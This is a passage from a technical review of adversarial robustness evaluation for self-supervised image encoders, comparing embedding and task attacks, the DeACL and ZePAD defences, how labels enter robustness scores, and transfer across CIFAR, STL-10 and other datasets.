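| PASCAL VOC | DeACL | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 43% |
| NYU-Depth | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |
| NYU-Depth | DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 23% |

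The embedding attack looks like a good substitute for the task attack in classification and segmentation on the original encoder, but it is a very poor one after DeACL finetuning. A tester who ran only the embedding attack on CIFAR-10 would report 73% robust accuracy and a three-point drop in clean accuracy, but PGD shows that robust accuracy is at most 2%. On Cityscapes, the finetuned encoder did slightly worse than the original under SegPGD.

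Longer finetuning didn't close the gap. Most of the gain under the embedding attack came in the first 10 of 100 epochs. Scores under the task attacks barely moved, except on STL-10, where they rose during the first 20 epochs.

The two DINOv2 encoders, which had no defence, mostly behaved like the original DINO. The embedding attack cut their classification accuracy to 0.06 or less in five of six cases, and their segmentation overlap to 0.03 or less in all six. The exception was the larger encoder on STL-10, whose accuracy was 0.20 under the embedding attack but 0.00 under PGD. An embedding attack can therefore miss many errors even on an encoder without adversarial training.

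For depth estimation, by contrast, the embedding attack was much weaker than the task attack on every encoder. For the smaller DINOv2 encoder, the error rose from 0.49 to 1.54 under the embedding attack and 2.60 under the task attack. For the larger one, it rose from 0.46 to 1.29 and 2.74, respectively. One possible reason is that the depth layer takes the class token together with each patch vector as input, while the embedding attack targeted only the patch vectors. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tests a task-agnostic attack on DINOv2, describes depth estimation as a very fine-grained task that depends on spatial relations among pixels rather than on one compressed vector. A large total displacement does not necessarily disturb those relations much.

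### Dataset mismatch, geometry or a failed search

Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the low PGD scores to a mismatch between datasets. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced DeACL, pretrained, finetuned and tested on CIFAR-10 and got 53.95% under PGD. Kowalczuk and colleagues pretrained and finetuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. DeACL clearly helped against PGD only on STL-10, which takes its labelled images from ImageNet.

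Results from Nern and colleagues support part of this explanation. Their ImageNet encoder was much less stable on some kinds of image than on others. Its average displacement was 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photographs), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). These distances are comparable because the encoder was the same each time. Almost no CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST image met the margin criterion, and accuracy fell steeply under attack.

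But Kowalczuk and colleagues' experiment differs from Zhang and colleagues' in more than its datasets. Kowalczuk and colleagues finetuned with a budget of 4/255 and attacked with 8/255. Doubling the test budget reduced RoCL's robust accuracy by about three quarters, so a doubled budget could explain much of the loss here too. Kowalczuk and colleagues also used no weight decay, a setting that strongly affected DeACL's score in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Finally, they say they generated the training adversarial examples on the original encoder. If their code does this, the finetuned encoder was never trained against attacks on itself.

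STL-10 is also a weak control because its images are larger than CIFAR-10's and the clean classifier already does better on it. An ImageNet classifier would have matched the finetuning data exactly, but the tests didn't include one.

Mismatch alone does not explain why the two attacks disagree on the same images. On STL-10, where the data match best, the gap between them is still 60 points. On CIFAR-10, at least 70% of the test images were classified correctly after the embedding attack and wrongly after PGD. For each of these images, the embedding attack may have found a longer displacement than PGD did, but one that doesn't cross a decision boundary, like (0, 3) in the example. Or it may have found a shorter one, in which case it failed at its own objective.

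DeACL gives some reason to expect the geometric explanation to hold. Its training attack pushes the representation away from the teacher's without using classes, so training suppresses the displacements that such an attack produces. Shorter displacements towards a class boundary may remain. Mismatch could make these more harmful, because classes that the encoder separates poorly have smaller margins.

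In segmentation, maximizing the total squared distance in embedding space can also produce a weaker attack on the task. Moving one patch vector by 4 adds 16 to the total, while moving ten by 1 each adds only 10. The embedding attack therefore favors the single large move, even though the ten smaller ones might change the predicted class in ten places.

A failed search is also plausible, because maximising distance is harder than attacking a fixed linear head. For small perturbations, $\Delta \approx J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. The margin then changes by $(w_y - w_k)^\top J\delta$. This is linear in $\delta$, so its gradient is constant and one signed-gradient step finds the best attack on class $k$. The squared distance is $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$, whose gradient is zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from random noise. It then tends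 to amplify whatever displacement the noise caused.

In an example with a two-pixel image, changing the pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ moves the representation by $(2\delta_1 + \delta_2,\ \delta_1 + 2\delta_2)$. Shifting both pixels in the same direction by $\epsilon$ moves the representation a distance of $4.24\epsilon$. But if the random start raises one pixel and lowers the other by nearly the same amount, every gradient step continues in those directions, and the attack moves the representation only $1.41\epsilon$. With small steps, this happens for one start in ten. If the head adds the two coordinates, a task attack finds the larger displacement from any start.

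Comparing the lengths of the two displacements on each image would distinguish the geometric explanation from a failed search, but Kowalczuk and colleagues do not report them. A tester could also start the embedding attack from PGD's result and keep the longest displacement found, so that it is never shorter than PGD's. If the embedding attack still missed most of the errors, the cause would be geometry. On present evidence, mismatch may explain why PGD scores differ between datasets, while the disagreement between the attacks comes from geometry, incomplete optimisation or both.

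Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of perturbation at once, and perhaps robust tuning for each intended task. Tuning for each task separately would give up the benefit of a shared encoder, and it is impractical for some systems. Belousov and colleagues give the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about images by combining a frozen image encoder with a language model. They say that adversarially training its encoder would require retraining the whole model.

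### Attacks built without knowledge of the task

An embedding attack is still a realistic threat, because an attacker who downloads a public encoder may not know what its users have built on it. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks designed for one task are the most effective on that task but transfer poorly to others, while attacks on the representation reduce performance on several tasks at once.

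In 2023, Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, introduced AdvEncoder, which makes a stricter assumption about the attacker. Their attacker has the encoder but doesn't know its pretraining data or the later task, and must find one perturbation that works on every image. A generator network turns a fixed random input into this universal perturbation. The attacker trains the generator on any available set of images, the surrogate data, to minimise

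$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{hfc} + \mathcal{L}_{q}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ reverses the contrastive objective, so lowering it makes an attacked image less similar to its clean version relative to other images. $\mathcal{L}_{hfc}$ rewards changes to the image's fine detail, and $\mathcal{L}_q$ keeps the perturbation small. Zhou and colleagues included the fine-detail term because they had noticed that a large perturbation may only move an image within its own class. They expected changes in texture to substitute for the missing labels by pushing images across class boundaries.

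Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 encoders trained with fourteen self-supervised methods, using a perturbation budget of 10/255. Averaged over eight combinations of surrogate data and test dataset, the attack succeeded on 61% to 88% of images, depending on the encoder. A visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded more often, on 78% to 95%. The perturbation also degraded image retrieval, reducing average precision for a SimCLR encoder on STL-10 from 73.58% to 21.76%. The attack remained effective after users finetuned the whole encoder on their own data.

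These are high success rates for an attacker with so little information, but AdvEncoder is a weak test of how robust an encoder is. A separate perturbation for each image can always do at least as much damage as one shared perturbation $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i} \ell_i(\delta_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if the perturbation causes an error on image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The difference can be large. In tests published in 2026, an undefended SimCLR encoder kept 47.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AdvEncoder at 10/255. Kim and colleagues' plain SimCLR encoder, with the same architecture and dataset, kept 0.63% under PGD at the smaller budget of 8/255. The undefended encoder's accuracy under AdvEncoder is also higher than RoCL's 40.27% under PGD.

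### ZePAD and its test attacks

The 47.13% is a baseline from *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, which introduces the defence ZePAD. The goal is to tune a system once against attacks made without knowledge of the task, and then use it for many tasks without losing clean accuracy.

ZePAD combines three encoders. The defender takes two public ones, pretrained with different methods, and finetunes them on labelled adversarial images. The defender trains the third on local data without attacks. Each encoder gets its own classification head with three layers. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability that branch $i$ outputs, its weight in the final prediction is

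$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}$$

A branch with a top probability of 0.9 gets about six times the weight of one at 0.5. ZePAD relies on the cleanly trained branch being more confident on clean images and the adversarially trained branches being more confident on attacked ones.

With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack from 22.41% without a defence to 78.27% on CIFAR-10, and from 13.11% to 86.97% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In both cases, the defender did the adversarial tuning on the same dataset used for the test. When the defender tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, accuracy under attack was 59.47%, so the benefit of a single tuning depends heavily on the later task.

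Much of the gain comes from combining encoders. In one ablation on animal photographs, a single undefended encoder scored 35.46% under attack, three encoders without adversarial tuning scored 59.40%, and full ZePAD scored 74.71%. The attacker had built the perturbation for one encoder, and it was less effective against a system that included others.

The table compares ZePAD's scores with those of other defences against the same attack on one encoder and dataset, a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and tested on STL-10. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training, and Gen-AF is a 2024 method for finetuning encoders securely.

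| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 22.19% | 19.04% | 3.15 |
| MART | 42.79% | 42.36% | 0.43 |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% | 0.13 |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% | 6.41 |
| ZePAD | 82.07% | 73.26% | 8.81 |

ZePAD has the highest accuracy under attack but also loses the most points, so its lead comes from its much higher clean accuracy. TRADES loses almost no accuracy, which suggests that AdvEncoder is a weak attack against TRADES-trained networks. With a MoCo v2+ encoder (another contrastive method), TRADES scored higher under attack (52.28%) than on clean images (50.50%). The baselines also look poorly tuned, as PGD adversarial training got only 22.19% of clean images right.

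ZePAD's 78.27% can't be compared with DeACL's scores under PGD or AutoAttack. It was measured under a universal perturbation at 10/255, while DeACL's scores are for a separate attack on each image at 8/255. ZePAD also used three encoders, tuned with labels, and deeper heads, whereas the DeACL scores are for one frozen encoder with a linear head.

An appendix reports tests in a scenario labelled "white-box", in which the attacker has both public encoders and knows their pretraining data, but still uses AdvEncoder and four other existing attacks. Average accuracy under AdvEncoder was 80.05% on CIFAR-10 and 89.10% on SVHN, slightly higher than against the less informed attacker. The two experiments used different sets of encoders, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, extra knowledge should help an attacker, and these attacks seem to have used little of it.

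None of the reported tests is an adaptive white-box attack on the complete system. Such an attack would run PGD separately on each image, through all three branches and the weights that combine them. Those weights are a likely weakness. If an attacker makes the cleanly trained branch 99% confident in a wrong class while the two robust branches give the correct class 60% each, the clean branch gets 73% of the weight and the system outputs the wrong class. ZePAD trains that branch with ordinary SimCLR, which had almost no robustness under PGD in Kim and colleagues' test. In the reported white-box scenario, the attacker doesn't have this encoder, so part of ZePAD's protection may depend on keeping it private.

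## Where labels enter a robustness score

RoCL, ACL and DeACL train an encoder without class labels, so researchers call them self-supervised or unsupervised. Their published robust accuracies still depend on labels, which can enter a score at four points. Pretraining can use labels, either as true classes or as pseudo-labels assigned by an algorithm. Labels are also used to train the task head, to compute the loss that the test attack increases, and to judge whether the attack succeeded. The table shows where four of the tests described so far use them.

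| Test | Pretraining | Task head | Attack's loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training, PGD | True classes | True classes | True classes | True classes |
| AdvCL, clean linear head, PGD | Cluster numbers | True classes | True classes | True classes |
| RoCL, clean linear head, PGD | None | True classes | True classes | True classes |
| DINO finetuned with DeACL, embedding attack | None | True classes | None | True classes |

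RoCL therefore avoids labels at only one of the four points. Measuring its 40.27% robust accuracy required training labels to fit the head, and test labels to run the attack and judge whether it succeeded. A measure avoids labels entirely only if it is computed from representations alone.

Labels can also guide the choice between trained networks. Jiang and colleagues keep the finetuned network with the highest robust accuracy on held-out validation images, and computing that accuracy requires the images' labels.

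### Pseudo-labels in pretraining

AdvCL gets its pseudo-labels by clustering another encoder's representations. Fan and colleagues varied that encoder and the number of clusters. They tested each frozen AdvCL encoder on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, using a linear head trained on clean images.

| Encoder used for clustering | Clusters | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pseudo-labels | – | 48.89% | 77.73% |
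| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50.10% | 80.34% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 49.21% | 79.52% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 10 | 50.16% | 78.27% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 100 | 49.27% | 78.08% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 10 | 50.12% | 79.93% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 100 | 49.16% | 79.07% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 together | 50.45% | 80.85% |

Pseudo-labels add 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 3.1 points of clean accuracy. The full AdvCL method, in the last row, clusters with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset that RoCL and ACL did not use in the same comparison. The ablation suggests that this gave AdvCL little unfair advantage, if any. With ten clusters, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 alone gives 50.10%, two fewer correctly classified test images than using SimCLR pretrained on ImageNet. Using an encoder trained on ImageNet's true classes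 adds four more correct images to SimCLR's total.

Fan and colleagues attribute the best result to the ImageNet SimCLR encoder, whose representations they expect to generalise better. But they report several clusterings together only for that encoder, so combining the clusterings could explain the result equally well.

The number of clusters has a larger effect. Increasing it from 10 to 100 lowers the score by about 0.9 points with each of the three encoders. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a tester who chooses ten clusters for that reason has used information about the labels. Combining five clusterings makes this choice unnecessary.

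### False negatives

In SimCLR, every other image in the batch is a negative, including images of the same class. A negative from the same class is called a false negative. If the batch has two pictures of cats, for example, the encoder can lower the loss by moving them apart. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) argues that such methods can't capture the class structure of the training data, because they count only views of the same image as similar.

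The loss also pushes hardest against the negatives that look most like the image. Its derivative with respect to the similarity between view $i$ and a negative $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{i,j}}{\partial\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_m)/\tau)}$$

The loss repels a negative with similarity 0.3 more strongly than one with similarity −0.2, by a factor of 2.7 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 148 at $\tau = 0.1$. Images of the same class tend to be more similar, so false negatives will often be among the most strongly repelled.

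Gupta and colleagues consider false negatives the main reason contrastive encoders are fragile. If all images repel each other, they spread evenly over the representation space instead of forming tight clusters, and many end up close to a class boundary. Their geometric derivation treats surface area on a high-dimensional sphere as if it were distance, so their measurements are better evidence. In a contrastive encoder trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, images of different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as images of the same class. With supervised contrastive learning, the ratio was 1.98.

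Supervised contrastive learning, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses true class labels to choose the pairs. All images of the same class are positives, and images of other classes are negatives. The loss pulls two cat pictures together, so there are no false negatives. However, pretraining needs a label for every image.

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways, all without adversarial examples, and tested them with AutoAttack at a budget of only 1/255. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 13.7% for label-free contrastive learning, 18.6% for ordinary supervised training and 24.3% for supervised contrastive learning. On CIFAR-100, label-free contrastive learning was again lowest at 8.7%, but ordinary supervised training (13.6%) did better than supervised contrastive learning (11.9%). At 8/255, the ordinary supervised and label-free networks both had zero robust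 accuracy on CIFAR-10, so using labels in pretraining doesn't replace adversarial training.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of false negatives, because supervised contrastive learning also pulls images of a class together. A label-free method by Gupta and colleagues comes closer. It stops treating an image as a negative once its similarity to the view exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the representations improve. On CIFAR-10 this raised the 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to supervised contrastive learning. When added to adversarial pretraining, it raised RoCL from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL from 39.8% to 41.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. False negatives therefore seem to account for part of the fragility, though a much smaller part after adversarial training.

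Public ImageNet encoders give some further support. BYOL, a self-supervised method without negatives, kept 17.34% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 4.41% for SimCLR and 16.16% for supervised training with the same architecture. However, BYOL and SimCLR differ in more than their use of negatives.

### Three training schemes with and without adversarial training

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compared label-free contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised training of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, the label-free networks were the least robust under PGD attacks. Adding either supervised loss to the label-free contrastive loss made them more robust.

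They then trained all three schemes adversarially. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. The two contrastive encoders are frozen, each with a clean linear head.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.33% | 53.20% | 32.52% | 10.50% |
| Supervised contrastive, as printed | 80.22% | 11.99% | 55.83% | 31.45% |
| Contrastive, no labels | 70.13% | 36.86% | 11.91% | 0.26% |

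The middle row must contain an error, because a network can't become more robust when the attacker's budget grows. Most likely, the 11.99% belongs in the last column and the other two scores each belong one column to the left. Supervised contrastive learning would then score 55.83%, 31.45% and 11.99%, close to ordinary supervised training at every budget.

The label-free encoder trails by about 20 points at 8/255. Its score of 11.91% is far below the roughly 40% that several groups have measured for RoCL, so this experiment exaggerates how much robustness is lost by pretraining without labels. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the best label-free methods were about as robust as supervised adversarial training.

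Adversarially finetuning the whole network changed the order. Ghofrani and colleagues report that the label-free scheme then consistently outperformed the other two, which hardly improved. They conclude that finetuning gives the label-free encoder the label information it missed in pretraining, while encoders trained with labels already have it. This fits the results on finetuning protocols, where the supervised encoder no longer ranked high after adversarial full finetuning.

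### How many labels the classifier gets

Most tests use the label of every training image to fit the head or finetune the network. Jiang and colleagues also tested ACL on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 10% or 1% of the training images (5,000 or 500 images).

The procedure starts by pretraining a network with ACL on all the images. A copy of the pretrained network then trains on only the labelled images, without attacks, and assigns a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image. Finally, adversarial training starts from the ACL weights and uses all the images, with true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere. The baselines were Selfie, an earlier self-supervised pretraining task, and UAT++, a semi-supervised adversarial training method used without pretraining.

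| Labels | | No pretraining | Selfie | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Robust accuracy | 50.43% | 50.37% | 51.09% |
| 10% | Clean accuracy | 70.79% | 72.16% | 76.66% |
| 1% | Robust accuracy | 30.46% | 37.75% | 50.67% |
| 1% | Clean accuracy | 41.88% | 53.54% | 75.66% |

The label budget alone determines whether pretraining appears to matter for robustness. ACL adds 20.2 points of robust accuracy with 1% of the labels but only 0.7 points with 10%, where Selfie adds nothing.

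Jiang and colleagues traced the difference to the pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, the network pretrained with ACL assigned the right class to 86.73% of the training images, compared with 46.75% for Selfie and 37.67% without pretraining. In the last two cases, most images in the final step therefore have wrong labels, and adversarial training teaches the network to predict those labels even when the images are perturbed.

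Contrastive learning is known to need few labels, so the 20-point gain may have little to do with the attacks during pretraining. Plain SimCLR might produce equally good pseudo-labels, but the comparison doesn't include it. Jiang and colleagues also tuned each method's settings with a grid search in the 1% test. A grid search needs labelled images to compare settings, so they may have used more than 500 labels in total.

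With labels for all images, ACL's gain over random weights was 3.5 points, more than with labels for 10% of them. The finetuning recipes were different, so the larger gain doesn't imply that pretraining becomes more useful as labels increase beyond 10%.

### Labels inside the attack

Testers normally run PGD against the true class of each image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a problem with using the true class, called label leaking. Networks trained on single-step attacks built from the true class scored much higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that a single step from the true class changes the image in a simple, predictable way, which the network can learn to recognise and use to identify the class.

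A clean linear head on a frozen self-supervised encoder has little opportunity to learn this, because neither has trained on attacks built from true classes. An adversarially trained head or network has trained on such attacks, but the paper describes the effect for single-step attacks, and most of the tests here use many steps.

The paper recommends attacking the class that the network predicts instead of the true class. This removes the true label from the attack's loss, but the attack can then correct a classifier's mistake. Suppose a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. An attack on the true class moves the image further from "cat", so the answer stays wrong. An attack on the predicted class moves it away from "dog", possibly to "cat", which the tester would record as a correct answer under attack. The tester can avoid this by counting every image misclassified before the attack as a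 failure.

An attack that uses neither labels nor a head can leave accuracy much higher than one that uses both. At 8/255, Ghofrani and colleagues' encoder, adversarially trained without labels, kept 65.88% accuracy when the attack raised the contrastive loss used in pretraining, but only 11.91% when the attack raised the classification loss through the head.

Labels alone don't explain this 54-point difference. For the supervised contrastive encoder, the attack on the pretraining loss used the true classes, yet accuracy was 59.36% at 4/255, 62.25% at 8/255 and 59.38% at 16/255. Accuracy did not fall when the budget quadrupled, so the attack is clearly missing many adversarial examples. Neither this attack nor the previous one uses the head, which determines the boundaries that the attacked image has to cross.

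### Fine and coarse labels

The same change in a representation can cause an error under one set of labels and be harmless under another. Suppose an encoder has two outputs $(a, b)$, and its classification head scores "cat" as $2a + b$, "dog" as $2a - b$ and "truck" as $-2a$. A picture of a cat has the representation (1, 0.4), so the scores are 2.4, 1.6 and −2. An attack moves the representation by (0, −0.6) to (1, −0.2). The scores become 1.8, 2.2 and −2, so the prediction changes to "dog".

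The attack succeeded if the labels are cat, dog and truck, but failed if they are animal and vehicle, because a dog is also an animal. No other displacement of length 0.6 would have succeeded with the coarse labels either, because $a$ would still be 0.4 or more, and "truck" can only win if $a$ is negative. The encoder, image and budget are the same in both cases, but robust accuracy on this image is 0% with fine labels and 100% with coarse ones.

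In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on supervised networks. They grouped CIFAR-10's ten classes under two coarse labels, animal (six classes) and vehicle (four). A prediction is correct under the coarse labels if it falls in the right group. They used an ordinary 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 and a second attack designed to cause coarse errors. The second attack runs PGD towards each class in the wrong group in turn until one attempt succeeds.

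| Training | Ordinary attack, fine labels | Ordinary attack, coarse labels | Coarse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.00% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 47.65% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| TRADES | 48.89% | 88.15% | 79.76% |

For the adversarially trained network, changing only the labels that decide success raises the score by 40 points. Under the ordinary attack, about three quarters of its wrong answers stayed within the correct group, compared with the 47% expected if they were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found a similar pattern in robust CIFAR-10 networks, where PGD's success rate between vehicles and animals dropped to almost zero.

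But much of that 40-point gain comes from using the wrong attack. The ordinary attack pushes towards whichever class is easiest to reach, usually one in the same group, so it is no longer a fair test when the labels are coarser. When the attack aims for the other group, the undefended network's score falls from 79.73% to zero. The choice of attack also changes the comparison between defences. TRADES leads adversarial training by less than one point in the middle column and by almost eight in the last. A tester who changes the labels that decide success therefore also has to change the labels in the attack's loss.

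When an encoder has many users, its robust accuracy on ten fine classes may be a poor guide to its robustness for a user who needs two coarse ones, and vice versa. A contrastive encoder is not trained to separate any particular set of classes, so neither score is more fundamental.

### Robustness among correctly classified images

Robust accuracy counts an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack as a failure. Some researchers want to separate these failures from those that the attacker caused. Ma and colleagues, for instance, define an adversarial example so that the classifier must get the clean image right. Gupta and colleagues report the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, which is one minus the ratio

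$$\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} = \frac{\text{images right both before and under attack}}{\text{images right before the attack}}$$

The two sides are equal if clean errors always count as failures. The ratio is then the probability that a correct prediction stays correct under attack.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy can change a ranking. Fan and colleagues tested frozen encoders on CIFAR-10 with a linear head trained on clean images. Under AutoAttack, AdvCL reached 42.57% accuracy and supervised adversarial training reached 42.22%. Their clean accuracies were 80.85% and 79.77%, so the ratios are 52.7% and 52.9%, which puts the supervised encoder ahead.

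The ranking reverses because AdvCL starts with more correct predictions than the supervised encoder but loses slightly more of them to the attack. Out of 10,000 test images, AdvCL gets 108 more right before the attack. The attack then breaks 3,828 of AdvCL's correct predictions and 3,755 of the supervised encoder's, a difference of 73, so AdvCL finishes 35 images ahead. Neither ranking is secure, since the choice of 10,000 test images alone gives each score an uncertainty of about half a point. On CIFAR-100, AdvCL is ahead on both measures, with 19.78% against 19.53% under AutoAttack and a ratio of 40.9% against 38.7%.

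The ratio helps show whether a method gained robust accuracy by making correct predictions more stable or by making more predictions correct. It is a poor score by itself, because a classifier can improve it by getting difficult images wrong even without an attack. A classifier that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy and a ratio of 100%.

This also happens with real networks. In Jiang and colleagues' test with 1% of the labels, the ratio is 67.0% for ACL, 70.5% for Selfie and 72.7% without pretraining, the reverse of their order by robust accuracy. ACL's whole advantage came from classifying more images correctly before the attack. Still, it classified half of all test images correctly under attack, compared with less than a third for the network without pretraining.

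## Whether robustness carries over to other datasets and tasks

A user may apply a robust encoder to new photographs, which requires only a new linear head, or to a task with a different kind of output, such as a segmentation map or the positions of objects. An encoder can stay robust on new photographs and still fail at segmentation, so each kind of transfer needs its own test.

What a transfer test measures depends on how the encoder was trained. For adversarially trained encoders such as RoCL, ACL and AdvCL, it measures whether the robustness gained in training carries over to new images and tasks. Ordinary encoders such as SimCLR have little robustness to carry over because they had no adversarial training, so comparing them shows only which kind of ordinary pretraining leaves an encoder least vulnerable to attack.

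### From CIFAR to STL-10

Fan and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and then trained new heads on STL-10. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for standard linear finetuning (SLF) with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | From CIFAR-100: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
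| Supervised | 54.70% | 30.45% | 22.26% | 51.11% | 23.63% | 19.54% |
| RoCL | 54.56% | 28.18% | 18.65% | 47.86% | 21.93% | 12.39% |
| ACL | 55.81% | 31.80% | 25.29% | 45.91% | 26.32% | 21.75% |
| AdvCL | 63.73% | 35.80% | 25.74% | 50.71% | 30.35% | 20.86% |

Some robustness clearly carries over to STL-10, but it is harder to say how much is lost because no encoder in the comparison was pretrained on STL-10. AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.57% on CIFAR-10 and 25.74% on STL-10. Its clean accuracy is also 17 points lower on STL-10, so part of the drop may come from STL-10 being a harder dataset.

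With pretraining on CIFAR-100, which method is more robust depends on the attack. AdvCL's robust accuracy is 4.0 points higher than ACL's under PGD but 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack. Fan and colleagues point out that AdvCL still has 4.8 points more clean accuracy, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But ACL's predictions are more stable, since its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 47% of its clean accuracy, compared with 41% for AdvCL. ACL is also more stable with pretraining on CIFAR-10 (45% compared with 40%), where AdvCL has slightly higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack only because it classifies many more clean images correctly.

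AdvCL's pseudo-labels may have improved its accuracy on those clean images, because the encoder that produced them was pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10's labelled images. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, using ImageNet for the clustering gave no benefit, but nobody repeated the ablation on STL-10. However, AdvCL pretrained on CIFAR-100 used the same clustering encoder and was no more accurate on clean STL-10 images than the supervised encoder.

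The supervised encoder and ACL swap ranks when tested on STL-10. The scores below are for AutoAttack, and AFF stands for adversarial full finetuning.

| Pretrained on | Protocol | Same dataset: supervised | ACL | STL-10: supervised | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLF | 42.22% | 39.13% | 22.26% | 25.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLF | 19.53% | 16.33% | 19.54% | 21.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | AFF | 46.19% | 49.27% | 33.10% | 32.50% |
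| CIFAR-100 | AFF | 21.61% | 23.63% | 29.18% | 28.68% |

With a frozen encoder, supervised pretraining is about three points ahead of ACL on the original dataset but two to three points behind on STL-10, so its advantage seems mostly limited to the classes it was trained on. After full finetuning, ACL leads by two to three points on the original dataset, but on STL-10 the two differ by at most 50 of the 8,000 test images. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that AFF on STL-10 gives the supervised encoder new images and labels to learn from.

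A method's rank on the pretraining dataset therefore poorly predicts its rank on another dataset, under either protocol. AdvCL is a partial exception, since it also ranks first on STL-10 after full finetuning from both pretraining datasets, with 34.70% and 30.51%.

### RoCL between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Kim and colleagues tested how well RoCL transfers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions. On CIFAR-10, an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 73.93% clean and 18.62% robust accuracy, while one pretrained on CIFAR-10 reached 83.71% and 40.27%. If the tests were otherwise alike, changing the pretraining images reduced clean accuracy by about a tenth and robust accuracy by more than half. A harder test set can't explain the loss, because both encoders were tested on the same images.

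In the other direction, RoCL reached 45.84% clean and 15.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. When Fan and colleagues reran RoCL with pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, it reached 49.53% and 18.79%. The transferred encoder scored less than four points lower on both measures, although the two results come from different groups' experiments.

Kim and colleagues present these transfers as a strength because RoCL beats a supervised adversarial transfer method that uses a larger network. That method had 17.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.63% on CIFAR-100. They took these scores from another paper, so the training and test settings may differ, and RoCL's lead of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that its robustness transfers better.

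Better transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than RoCL's 18.62% robust accuracy seems possible. Nern and colleagues took a network from supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-100, trained a linear head on clean images, and measured 70.9% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their network, a Wide-ResNet-34-10, had about four times as many parameters as RoCL's ResNet-18. Their PGD attack may also have been weaker than usual, since each step was 0.7 times the perturbation budget. They chose that step size because it moved the representation furthest, and it may work less well for attacking a task. Even so, the gap of more than 23 points suggests that RoCL's result reflects its encoder more than a general limit on transfer.

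### A bound for every linear head

Nern and colleagues also prove how much robustness a linear head must inherit from the encoder. Their margin criterion for single images came up in the discussion of embedding attacks. A second theorem bounds the average loss, and for classification it gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; 2\,\max_k \|w_k\| \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i) \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

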